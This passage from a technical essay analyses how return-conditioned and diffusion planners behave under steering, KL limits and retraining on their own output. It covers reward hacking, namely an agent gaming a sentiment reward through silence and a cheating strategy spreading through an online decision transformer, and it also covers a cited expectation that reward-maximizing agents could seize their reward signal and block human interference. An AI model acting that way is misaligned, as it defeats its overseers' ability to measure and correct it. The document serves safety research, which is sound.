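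The gold task contains a small mismatch of this kind. Jeon and colleagues guided plans using the total distance from the gold to every point on the route, although the agent needs to touch the gold only once. A planner that optimized this score too hard would send the agent to the gold and keep it there. They prevented this by fixing the final goal and selecting among plans by their closest approach to the gold. A proper test would leave such a mismatch uncorrected and record both the proxy score and the true score as steering increases. Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic and insulin tasks already measure a proxy and a true reward separately, so researchers could train a diffusion planner on ordinary behavior in those tasks and then steer it with the proxy.

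## What happens when a decision transformer is asked for unusually high returns

An operator steers a decision transformer by requesting a return, rather than by using guidance or selection. If some recorded trajectories reached that return, Bayes' rule determines what a perfectly trained network would do. If none did, the network's behavior depends on how it extrapolates.

### Rare requests and requests outside the data

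Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) analyzed the first case in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* For a network with unlimited data, the probability of action a in state s, given a requested return g, is

π(a | s, g) = p(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

Here p(a | s) is how often the recorded agents took the action in that state, P(g | s, a) is how often return g followed the action, and P(g | s) is how often return g followed the state. As with conditioning on whole plans, requesting return g can make an action at most 1/P(g | s) times as likely as it was in the recorded behavior. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same formula to several scores at once, so an operator could request, for example, a fast trip with no collisions.

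With plenty of data, asking for a high return works roughly like imitating the best recordings. Chen and colleagues compared the decision transformer with networks that imitated only the highest-scoring 10%, 25% or 40% of the data, or all of it. On eight datasets of simulated movement, the decision transformer averaged 56.1, while the imitators averaged 56.7, 52.7, 49.4 and 39.5, respectively. Asking for a high return worked about as well as a quantilizer's rule of copying the top tenth. On Atari video games, where the researchers used much less data, the decision transformer did far better than the top-10% imitator, probably because it also learned from the weaker recordings. On Breakout, it scored 267.5 and the imitator scored 28.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

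If no recording reached the return, P(g | s) is zero and the formula becomes 0/0. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this an extrapolation request and says that the training objective does not constrain the result. In practice, there is no sharp line between this case and the one where some recordings reached the return. A return that people achieve once in a million attempts will probably be missing from 10,000 recordings, and a network learns very little from a single example.

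### Requests above the best recording

In the first tests, Chen and colleagues varied the requested return over a wide range, and on every task the achieved return was highly correlated with it. The two matched almost perfectly on the game Pong and on two simulated bodies, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, a submarine game, the model could exceed the best return in the data when asked to. But it scored only 2.5 on a scale where a professional scores 100, so it had a lot of room to improve by ordinary means.

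*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) tested the decision transformer and RvS on three datasets of a simulated walker. RvS, by Scott Emmons and colleagues, is a simpler network that takes only the current state and the average reward requested for the remaining steps. As the requested return rose, the decision transformer's performance leveled off on all three datasets. On the dataset with mostly low returns, RvS improved as the request rose toward the best return in the data, then got much worse as the request went higher.

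Their remedy changes the training:

1. Sort the recordings into 20 groups by return, and train more often on the high-return groups.
2. Take the recordings in the top 5%, and inflate their return labels by a random amount, so that each label is at least as high as the best return in the data.
3. Train the network to output the recorded actions in spite of the inflated labels.

The network thus learns to act as in the best recordings when the requested return is extremely high. Nguyen and colleagues used the last two steps only for RvS. The table gives scores when the operator requests an expert's return, on the same scale as for the diffusion planners. "Medium" data come from an agent about a third as good as the expert, and "replay" data come from the whole training history of such an agent.

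| Task and data | RvS | RvS with remedy | Decision transformer | Decision transformer with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Walker, replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| Hopper, replay | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 76.9 |
| Average of nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

In the worst case, an expert-level request made RvS perform no better than random behavior. The inflated labels seem to provide most of the protection against this failure. On HalfCheetah with medium data, inflating the labels alone raised the score from 16.2 to 40.7, while training more often on good recordings lowered it to 4.0.

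The remedy still allowed some extrapolation. When Nguyen and colleagues requested five times the best return in the data on the games Seaquest and Qbert, the network earned much more than that best return. A simpler safeguard is to cap every request near the best recorded return, but they found no cap that suited RvS on every dataset. RvS did best with a request at 80% of the maximum on one walker dataset and at the maximum on the other two.

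### Whether leveling off is caution

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the decision transformer's performance levels off because the network can ignore the requested return. Its attention layers compute how much weight each input gets, and the return and the state are separate inputs, so it can give an unusual return little weight and still predict a sensible action from the states. RvS cannot do this. Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea by merging the return and the state into a single input at each time step. The modified transformer's performance followed the requested return closely and fell quickly once that return went beyond the data.

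The leveling off therefore looks like a side effect of how engineers arrange the inputs. It is useful because it keeps a robot walking when an operator requests too high a return, but nobody designed it as a safeguard, and a small change to the network can remove it.

A network that doesn't respond to extreme requests may not respond to ordinary ones either. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested several versions of the decision transformer with requests at intervals of 100, running 30 episodes for each. They consistently found a large gap between the requested and achieved returns, and on HalfCheetah the request made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues had reported a near-perfect match on HalfCheetah, so the result probably depends on the data and details of the network. An unresponsive model may stay close to its training data, but the operator can't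 make it more careful by changing the request.

Efforts to make decision transformers respond to requests can bring optimization back. Yang and Zhang train a second network to estimate each action's value, meaning the total reward that will follow it, and penalize the decision transformer whenever a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value. They prove that, under idealized assumptions, ever-higher requests lead to the action with the highest estimated value. They consider this better than erratic behavior, which is reasonable if the estimates are good. But it amounts to maximizing a learned function, which the original decision transformer avoids. At moderate requests, the imitation part of the training still keeps the network's actions close to those in the data.

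Training on inflated return labels, as Nguyen and colleagues do, comes closer to real caution because it explicitly teaches the network to return to recorded behavior, but specifically to the behavior with the highest scores. If the best scores at a call center belong to an employee who hung up on every customer, the network will learn to hang up whenever a user requests too high a score.

### Requests that select for luck

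A request can also go wrong when the data contain many examples of it. Suppose that a safe action always pays 5. A risky action pays 10 one time in ten and loses 10 the other nine times, so it averages −8. The people in the recordings choose each action half the time and average −1.5. An operator sees that the best recorded return is 10 and requests it. Only the risky action ever paid 10, so Bayes' rule gives it a probability of

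0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1.

The model takes the risky action every time and averages −8, much worse than the people it learned from.

The model still chooses an action from its data. People gambled in half of the recorded choices, so the probability of gambling only doubles, and the KL divergence from the recorded choices is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. If people had gambled only 1% of the time, their average return would have been 4.87, and a model asked for a return of 10 would still gamble every time.

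The reward in this example is correct, but luck has the same effect as an error in the score. A return is the average value of the chosen actions plus luck, so selecting for high returns partly selects for luck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the result as a preference for actions whose returns have a high upper tail over actions with a high average return.

This matters for safety because dangerous shortcuts often succeed. Suppose that drivers overtake on a blind bend on one trip in 1,000, and that one in 100 of these overtakes causes a crash. If careful trips are never very fast, every very fast trip in the recordings includes an overtake that went well. A planner asked for a very fast trip will overtake on a blind bend every time and crash on one trip in 100, compared with one in 100,000 for the recorded drivers.

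Requests for modest returns can cause the same problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a task with three actions, which the agent in the training data chose equally often. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third is also a gamble. When asked for a return of 1, the model takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, even though the first action would always meet the request. More data does not help, because the model has already learned the frequencies in the data correctly. In a test on the puzzle game 2048, ordinary return conditioning performed the same with 5% of the data as with all 5 million frames.

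Bad luck can also raise a reasonable target beyond the returns in the data. Suppose the first gamble, where people choose each action half the time, has two rounds, and an operator requests a total of 15. One recording in 20 reached this total, with one safe round and one winning gamble. The model gambles in the first round half the time and usually loses 10. The program subtracts this negative reward from the target, raising it to 25, but the remaining round can pay at most 10. This happens in 45% of episodes and forces the network to extrapolate.

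### When high requests are reliable

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on how far the average return can fall short of the request. Their result has three conditions:

- From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recordings reach the requested return.
- At each step, the world departs from one fixed outcome with a probability of at most ε.
- The request falls by the amount of each reward received, as it does in a decision transformer.

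If an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

For example, if H is 10, ε is one in 1,000, and half of the recordings reach the requested return, the shortfall is at most 0.4. If only 1% reach it, the limit is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because no return can exceed 10. The rarer a return is, the more likely the recordings that reached it did so by luck. The researchers also found examples in which the shortfall is about as large as the formula allows.

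In a fully predictable world, ε is zero, and a perfectly trained network achieves the requested return on average if the request satisfies the other two conditions. With limited data, a request for a rare return can fail even in a predictable world. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a small predictable problem in which the better first action leads to a higher return only after a long run of good choices that the recorded agents rarely made. For an episode of H steps, a network needs about 10^(H/2) recordings to learn to prefer that action, which is 10 billion when H is 20. Methods that learn the value of individual actions avoid this problem because they need each move to appear somewhere in the data, but not all in the same recording.

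They also tested this in simulation. A point wandered across a plane, earning 1 per step in a central goal region and losing 1 per step in a ring around it. The ring was larger than the goal, so hardly any recording ended with a positive total. Neither RvS nor the decision transformer achieved positive returns, but both performed well when the reward instead increased gradually toward the goal.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also showed that return conditioning cannot in general join the good part of one recording to the good part of another, even with unlimited data. This limits what the method can achieve, but it may also make a decision transformer less likely than Diffuser to assemble a harmful plan from harmless pieces.

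### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues showed that a perfectly trained model can reliably meet a request exactly when knowing that an episode met it would not help someone predict what the world does next, given everything that has happened so far and the agent's actions. In the two-action gamble, knowing that the return was 10 reveals that the risky action succeeded, so the request depends on luck and the model cannot meet it reliably.

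Their method, ESPER, replaces the return labels. One network sorts the recordings into clusters, while a second is trained to predict the world's responses using the cluster labels. The first network is penalized when the labels help, so the clusters come to reflect the agent's behavior and not its luck. ESPER then labels each recording with its cluster's average return and trains a decision transformer on these averages. In the two-action gamble, the safe cluster gets a label of 5 and the risky one gets −8. The highest return that can be requested is now 5, and requesting it leads to the safe action.

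Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with an ordinary decision transformer and with conservative Q-learning, which learns cautious estimates of the value of actions. They tested the methods on their three-action gamble, Connect Four and a simplified 2048. The Connect Four opponent will not play in the rightmost column on 20% of its turns, and some of the recorded games came from a player who always used that column and relied on the opponent failing to block. The table gives average returns at the best request, out of a maximum of 1.

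| Task | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar remedy in *Dichotomy of Control*. One network learns a label that summarizes the rest of an episode, under a constraint that keeps information about future luck out of the label. Another network predicts the average return for each label. To act, the program draws many labels and conditions its actions on the one with the highest predicted return. Yang and colleagues proved that the predicted average equals the actual average if training is perfect and the world behaves as it did in the data.

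In one test by Yang and colleagues, a model chooses between an action that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and another that gives the same reward with probability 0.1. If the recorded agent took the better action only 10% of the time, it averaged 0.18. An ordinary return-conditioned model asked for a return of 1 chooses each action equally often and averages 0.5, so conditioning on lucky outcomes can still improve on poor data. Their method came close to the best possible average of 0.9. It also outperformed the decision transformer on a slippery frozen lake when the data were poor, and on most of the simulated robots to which they added noise.

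Neither method corrects a reward that measures the wrong thing, and both depend on how well a network can separate behavior from luck. Paster and colleagues warn that ESPER may fail where the world is hard to model, and that its training can be sensitive to the engineer's settings. Choosing the label with the highest predicted return can also favor labels whose returns the second network overestimates. Best-of-n has the same weakness when it uses a learned critic.

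### Drawing targets from the model's own predictions

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, let the model set its own target. They trained one network on recordings from 41 Atari games, made by other AI agents at every stage of learning. A good return in one game may be impossible in another, so a single fixed request would suit few of them. Their network also learns to predict the return that will follow from the current situation. At every moment, the program does the following:

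1. Predict the probability of each possible future return R, from −20 to 100.
2. Multiply each probability by exp(κ(R + 20)/120), with κ set to 10, and rescale the results to add up to one.
3. Draw a target return from these new probabilities, then draw an action conditional on it.

This applies reward tilting to the request. The highest return gains a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, relative to the lowest, so a high target becomes common only if the network already gives it a reasonable probability. Suppose the network predicts a return of 20 with a probability of 90%, 40 with a probability of 10%, and 100 with a probability of one in a million. After tilting, the program requests 40 about 37% of the time and 100 about once in 1,800 draws, whereas an operator who fixed the target at 100 would request it every time.

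The target also falls after a bad loss because the predicted returns fall, whereas an ordinary decision transformer would raise its target to make up for the loss. This protection depends on the accuracy of the predictions, which may be poor in an unfamiliar situation.

Lee and colleagues also tried sampling 128 returns from a slightly flattened version of the model's predictions and requesting the highest. This worked about as well, and it makes any target at most 128 times as likely as it was under the flattened predictions.

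The largest model in "Multi-Game Decision Transformers" reached 126% of human performance on a typical game, compared with 101% for the training data. It beat a version trained only to imitate the data in 31 of the 41 games. In several games, its three best attempts scored well above the best recording in the data, so asking for plausible returns did not limit the model to the scores it was trained on.

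These Atari games hardly test the luck problem, because they are nearly deterministic and Lee and colleagues switched off the random repetition of actions that researchers sometimes add. Tilting the predictions toward high returns does not remove luck from them. In the single-round gamble with returns from −10 to 10, the same rule with κ at 10 would set the target return to 10 about 55% of the time. The model would gamble each time that happened and would average about −2.1, compared with −1.5 for the people in the recordings.

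## Whether the learned model is a reference people can trust, before and after retraining

In the mathematics so far, we treated the behavior model as a perfect copy of the people in the recordings. Real models learn from limited recordings that cannot cover every situation. A limit on KL divergence therefore keeps a planner close to an approximation of people, and that approximation may allow actions that the people would never take. The gap between the model and the people can grow if engineers retrain the model on the planner's own plans.

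### Close to the model but far from the people

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove this with only two outcomes. Suppose call-center staff never cut off a call, but the behavior model gives this a probability of 1%. The model is still a very good copy by the usual standard, since KL(staff‖model) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A planner that follows the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the staff, because it sometimes cuts off calls and they never do. Its divergence from the staff would still be infinite if a better model reduced the 1% to one in a million.

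The usual training objective allows this. It minimizes KL(people‖model), which heavily penalizes a model for ruling out something people do, but hardly penalizes it for giving a little probability to things they never do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes the same point about language models, which sometimes write things no person would. It suggests that the loss of variety after reward training might improve safety, because the model produces fewer such outputs.

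Without steering, the planner cuts off 1% of calls. Steering toward closed calls can raise this to 100% with a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the model. Taylor's bound on the expected harm from a quantilizer has the same weakness, because it depends on the average harm of the model's plans. Human records are not enough to estimate that average if the model does harmful things that people never do.

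### How a new situation weakens the limit

A careful imitator has good reason to assign some probability to behavior it has not observed. Data on how staff behave with their current phone system, for example, may not show how they will behave after a new one arrives. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator of this kind, based on a theory of prediction called Solomonoff induction. The imitator gives every computer program that might predict people's actions a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so short programs start with much more weight than long ones. It then updates these weights by Bayes' rule.

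By their main theorem, once something happens for the first time, some policy gets nearly the highest reward that the imitator's world model predicts is possible, while its total divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed limit. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the reward function, the new event, and a number computed from the target reward and the history so far, and it includes a constant for some general-purpose code. It doesn't depend on how long the policy runs or how careful the demonstrators were.

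The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators' actions.
2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until the new event, and afterwards predicts the actions of a reward-seeking policy that it finds by search.
3. If the second program is L bits longer, its prior weight is 2^L times smaller.
4. Until the event happens, the two programs predict the same things, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
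5. Do this for every program. When the event happens, at least a fraction 2^(−L) of the imitator's total weight is on the reward-seeking policy. An agent that follows this policy therefore has a total divergence of at most L × ln 2 nats.

Switching to cutting off every call adds to the planner's divergence only once if the model treats the switch as a single event. If a model instead treats every call separately and gives each cut-off a probability of 1%, a planner that cuts off 100 calls in a row has a divergence of about 460 nats. But if a model gives a probability of one in 20,000 to the staff cutting off every call once the new phones arrive, a planner can cut off all 100 calls with a divergence of 9.9 nats, and cutting off the next 1,000 adds nothing.

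More recordings help, but very slowly. As they accumulate, the simplest event that has not yet happened takes more bits to describe, which raises the limit. Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem does not show that a very tight limit on divergence would fail. If L were 100 bits, the reward-seeking policy could have a divergence of up to 69 nats, far more than the 2 nats in the earlier examples. But the limit has to cover all the planner's actions, and a planner that diverges by 0.01 nats per action would reach 69 nats after only 6,900 actions.

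Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to some alternatives. With a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves between outcomes, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the base distribution copies people perfectly. Limiting how much each plan's probability can rise would work better than limiting KL divergence or total variation distance. A top-1% quantilizer could raise the probability of the one-in-20,000 switch to at most one in 200, though that is still too high if the switch is catastrophic.

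### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model whose base version only predicts text. They trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's. A second network scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

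Mixtral was also the agent's base distribution. The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token but could not find a weight that worked, because the agent either ignored the penalty once it found a strategy with a high enough reward or never learned anything. They then built a network that could not exceed a divergence of 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

With a divergence allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and gets a reward of 0.5, and silent turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. It used much of its allowance in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent added little divergence. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior but could not sustain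 it as consistently.

GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and rated the unsteered teacher better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. It also rated the unsteered teacher more complex or unpredictable than the 10-nat teacher in 71% of comparisons, and more so than the 20-nat teacher in 96%.

A planner diverges from its model by 10 nats if it always does something that the model does in about one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the 10-nat agent diverged more from real people than from Mixtral, as the two-outcome proof allows.

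They also made the conversations longer without changing the limit on total divergence, which lowered the average divergence per token. Silence was about as common as before with a limit of 10 nats and more common with a limit of 20. The average divergence per token is therefore a poor guide to how strange a planner's behavior is.

The experiment was small, with three agents at each limit after the researchers discarded one that had learned too little, and the result was no worse than bad teaching. It also doesn't test the theory's step that policies with nearly the highest reward tend to be simple, since silence is simple for reasons other than earning a high reward.

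### Which assumptions today's planners may not meet

No computer can run Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues use it to represent extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and they cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate its bias toward short programs. Even if that argument is roughly right, a real network may assign an odd behavior far more or less probability than the ideal imitator would.

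The worst outcomes also require an agent that can find a policy with nearly the highest reward. Cohen and colleagues expect that such a policy could involve taking control of the reward signal and stopping people from interfering. They consider the systems in their experiment too weak to find such a policy.

For a small departure from the learned model to change a planner's behavior permanently, the model's predictions must also depend on what the planner has already done. Language models and decision transformers condition on recent history, so a few odd actions can make further odd actions likely. Diffuser begins each new plan from the current state alone, so it would have to depart from its model again every time it replans, unless its earlier actions had already put it in an unusual state. This may make Diffuser's behavior harder to change permanently at a low total divergence, which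 an experiment like the one with Mixtral could test.

### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy is to restrain the planner with the help-seeking imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The imitator keeps every model of the demonstrator that is still reasonably plausible and deliberately underestimates each action's probability by using the lowest value that any of these models gives. If one of these models predicts that staff never hang up, the imitator gives hanging up a probability of zero.

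As long as the imitator keeps the correct model among its candidates, it never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A planner then diverges from the demonstrator no more than it diverges from the imitator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the demonstrator. The planner also cannot do anything the demonstrator would never do. Engineers can make the imitator very unlikely to discard the correct model by having it keep more models, but this leads to more disagreement and more questions.

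In a simulated test, the imitator took over restaurant recommendations for a travel agent with three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. It handled about 12,300 recommendations per run and requested help an average of 487 times, about 4% of the time. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

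The method has serious costs:

- Nobody knows how to build a practical version for large networks. Cohen and colleagues think that training several models and taking the lowest probability might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same possibility.
- The proof assumes that the correct model of the demonstrator is among the candidates from the beginning.
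- Someone has to be available to answer. The probability of asking approaches zero, but the guarantee is loose enough to allow questions about 1% of the time after a million steps. A driverless car often cannot wait for an answer.
- The planner may find no acceptable action and have to stop.
- Staying close to people limits performance. Cohen and colleagues hope for results somewhat better than human, but they don't expect the best possible ones.

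### Asking for work that no person would produce

The behavior model may also be a poor reference because what it predicts could come from AI systems rather than people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, the players were probably two brilliant people, but in 2022 they were almost certainly computers. As AI systems improve, the same becomes true of more kinds of work. A request for an extraordinary result may then lead a model to predict what an AI system would write, and that system might be dangerous. Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, had earlier raised a version of this concern about quantilizers.

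A model is more likely to imitate an AI system instead of a person when asked for something people rarely produce. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a document coming from a hidden AI system that can produce whatever readers ask for. If people produce the requested result in one document in 100, Bayes' rule implies that the model will imitate the AI system in about 1% of its samples. That share rises to about 99% if people produce the result in only one document in a million.

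A model that imitates a malicious superintelligence can be risky even if it is not superintelligent itself, just as a person of ordinary ability who tried hard to act like one would be dangerous to trust. The training data need not contain such a system, because the model only has to assign some probability to one existing. Some early evidence suggests that models predict whether an AI wrote a text. A version of GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and then attributed it to "an AI writer", though its training as an assistant may have encouraged this.

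The paper considers several remedies. An operator could ask the model only about the near future, when there has been less time to build a dangerous system, or describe a world where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. Engineers could remove AI-written text from the training data. None of these fully solves the problem, because the model may predict that a dangerous system already exists and can fake the evidence or influence what people write.

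The simplest suggestion is to request less ambitious results. An operator can make increasingly ambitious requests and stop when the results no longer improve, because going further adds risk with no benefit. A decision transformer lets the operator choose an exact return, which makes this easier but also makes it easier for a careless operator to request far too much.

This concern hardly applies to a robot that has learned only from people folding laundry, but it applies more to language models and to planners trained on a mixture of human and machine behavior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that training a model on its own output makes the problem worse, because it gives the model direct evidence that what it is trying to predict comes from an AI system.

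### How small steps add up

Retraining on the planner's own plans is nevertheless the usual way to surpass the people in the recordings. The planner samples plans with mild steering, and engineers train a new behavior model on the results. They then steer the new model just as mildly and repeat the process.

If the sampling is exact and each new model learns its data perfectly, the effect is easy to calculate. The first round of reward tilting gives

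p₁(τ) ∝ p(τ) exp(βR(τ)).

The second round tilts p₁ instead of p, so

p₂(τ) ∝ p₁(τ) exp(βR(τ)) ∝ p(τ) exp(2βR(τ)).

Each further round adds another βR to the exponent. After n rounds,

pₙ(τ) ∝ p(τ) exp(nβR(τ)),

which is the same as a single round at strength nβ. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million plan that scores 20, the planner chose the rare plan about 2% of the time at β = 0.5. After a second round at the same strength, it would choose that plan 99.8% of the time.

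Measuring each round's divergence only from the previous model can hide how far the planner has moved from the original. If scores follow a bell curve, the divergence from the original grows with the square of the number of rounds. Ten rounds that each move the planner 0.02 nats from the previous model move it 2 nats from the original, and 50 rounds move it 50 nats. Engineers can avoid this buildup by always measuring the KL penalty from the original model. The best policy is then the same in every round, so the planner also stops improving once it reaches that policy.

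The effect of keeping only the best plans compounds in the same way. If each round keeps the top 10%, two rounds leave the top 1% of the original distribution, and six leave the top one-millionth. A quantilizer that looks mild in every round can therefore make a plan up to a million times more likely than it was originally. Six rounds need about 60 draws for each plan kept, ten per round, while selecting one plan in a million directly needs about a million draws. Retraining thus removes much of the inefficiency that Jermyn expected to discourage developers.

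Real models do not learn perfectly, so the result will differ from what the formula predicts. A batch of 10,000 plans has only about a 1% chance of containing a particular one-in-a-million plan. If the batch does not contain that plan, the next model's probability for it depends on how the network generalizes, and could be higher or lower than predicted.

Retraining changes the model because the samples are selected. In the comments on Marks's proposal, Korbak pointed out that if a model also simulated the environment and the rewards, and trained on its own unselected samples, the updates would cancel out on average. New information has to come from outside the model, for example from the environment's rewards.

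### The online decision transformer

Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, built a system that retrains on its own behavior. After ordinary training on recordings, it repeats this loop:

1. Fill a memory with the highest-scoring recordings.
2. Request a return twice as high as an expert's, and run one episode with some randomness in the actions.
3. Replace the oldest episode in the memory with the new one.
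4. Label the new episode with the return it actually achieved, train on samples from the memory, and go back to step 2.

The relabeling prevents the network from learning that a mediocre episode earned twice an expert's return. Without it, performance soon stopped improving. The loop doesn't preserve the original recordings, so the planner's own episodes gradually replace them.

Zheng and colleagues allowed their model 200,000 steps of practice. Its scores on eight datasets of simulated movement rose by an average of about 6 points. Implicit Q-learning started with higher scores and gained less than 1 point on average, so the two finished about equal. The model's score rose from 67 to 98 on one hopping dataset but fell slightly on one running dataset. In a small maze with a four-legged robot, its success rate rose from 53% to 89%.

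The practice also changed how the network responded to requested returns. Before the practice, the return achieved on the hopping task depended strongly on the return requested, up to a point. Afterwards, almost any request above a very low return produced about the same result. Zheng and colleagues think the network may have settled on a single policy. If so, an operator could no longer get more cautious behavior by requesting a lower return.

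They also tried setting the request at a percentile of the returns in the memory, as Marks prefers. On the hopping task where they tested it, this milder rule performed worse than always requesting twice an expert's return, and lower percentiles did worse than higher ones. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024) reports that the online decision transformer performed poorly when it had no recordings to start from, and that asking for too high a return was sometimes catastrophic. None of these experiments tested for reward hacking.

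### How fast a new trick spreads

Marks based much of *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* on the online decision transformer, though he was most interested in a version that requests the top 5% of past returns. He acknowledged that retraining could weaken the protection that human recordings give, but he expected new behavior to spread slowly. When the agent first discovers a deceptive strategy, that strategy is still unusual in its data, so it would appear only occasionally at first, and people would have time to notice it and score it low.

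A commenter disagreed, expecting the agent to switch to the new trick immediately. The commenter argued that a capable network learns a model of its environment, and one success can be enough to change its whole strategy, just as a rat that finds food in a new arm of a maze may go straight there the next time. One enormous reward would also change the network's estimate of a top-5% return.

Marks replied that this misunderstood the method. The program calculates the top 5% of episodes from the memory, so the network's own estimates of returns do not matter. If the memory holds 10,000 episodes and one is a reward hack, the top 5% contains 500 episodes, including the hack. A network that always hacked the reward would fail to predict the other 499, so the network should hack the reward about once in 500 episodes.

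Marks is right about the first step if the network learns its data accurately, but the later steps are faster than his argument suggests. If the hack outscores everything else, every new instance joins the top 500 and makes the next one more likely. The number of hacks then doubles about every 350 episodes. After about 3,100 new episodes, hacks fill the top 500 and the agent cheats every time, though less than a third of the memory has changed. People would have plenty of time to intervene if each episode were a day of work in a kitchen, but a simulator might run all 3,100 in minutes.

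The commenter's prediction fits the original online decision transformer better. On the hopping task, its target return is always 7,200, while an expert gets about 3,600. If a hack achieved 7,200, it would be the only episode in memory that matched the target, so exact conditioning would select it every time. A real network might need more than one example to learn the hack.

Marks's tomato experiment could help settle this, because he also wanted to let the agent practice and to record whether cheating appears suddenly or in scattered attempts. He proposed another experiment to measure how long an agent takes to discover a known trick for getting unlimited points in the game Qbert.

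### Keeping some of the original data

Marks also suggested always drawing a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human recordings. In the example above, this would not slow the hack. Although the human recordings contain no hacks, a request for the top 5% excludes those recordings once there are enough hacks to fill that 5%.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues worked out the general theory for image models in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). Programs such as Midjourney show a user four images, and the one the user picks may end up in a later model's training data. In the theory, a user sees K samples and picks each with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, though no user has to write that reward down. As K grows, one round of picking and retraining approaches exact tilting at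 β = 1, and t rounds approach tilting at β = t.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that if the model trains only on the chosen samples and learns them perfectly, it ends up producing only the samples with the highest available reward, in their original relative proportions. In one experiment, they generated 50,000 small images per round and kept 2,500, favoring those that a classifier recognized as airplanes. Within ten rounds, the model produced almost only airplanes. In another experiment, they favored any image that the classifier was confident about. This reward was not based on category, but the proportions of the ten categories still became increasingly unequal because the classifier is more confident about some categories than others.

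But when two-thirds of the training data were real images from the original dataset, the categories stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward rose for a while before leveling off.

If half the training data comes from the original recordings, every ordinary plan stays at least half as common in the training data as it was in the recordings. The model therefore cannot lose normal behavior, and KL(original‖new) never exceeds ln 2. But this is the reversed divergence, which does not limit how common a rare plan can become. Suppose a plan has a probability of one in a million, and users always pick it when it appears among four choices. While the plan is rare, selection makes it four times as common each round, and mixing in the original data reduces this to a factor of two. After 20 rounds, the plan makes up about 40% of the model's output, and eventually settles at about 46%.

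Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on the divergence in the direction that matters, but only if the selected samples make up less than 1/K of the data, where K is the number of samples users choose among. Selection can multiply a plan's share by at most K, so under this condition a rare plan's share cannot keep growing from round to round. For example, if selected samples make up 20% of the data and users choose among four, no plan ever becomes more than four times as likely as it was originally. If selected samples make up half the data, the theorem gives no limit for any K of 2 or more.

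The same calculation applies to Marks's top-5% rule, which can make a plan 20 times as likely in a single round. The planner's own episodes would have to make up less than 5% of the training data, not half. At 2%, a plan could become at most about 1.6 times as common in the data as it was in the recordings. In the planner's output, it could become at most about 33 times as common as in the recordings, because the planner still selects from the top 5%. The planner would also learn very slowly from its own discoveries.

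These limits hold even if the evaluator is wrong, but a bad evaluator can still cause harm above the threshold. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an attacker manipulated which samples the model trained on, and a limited amount of real data did not prevent the harm. People's preferences may also shift as they see more of a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies this case and proposes steering the model and its users' preferences by choosing the original data and their share of the training mixture.
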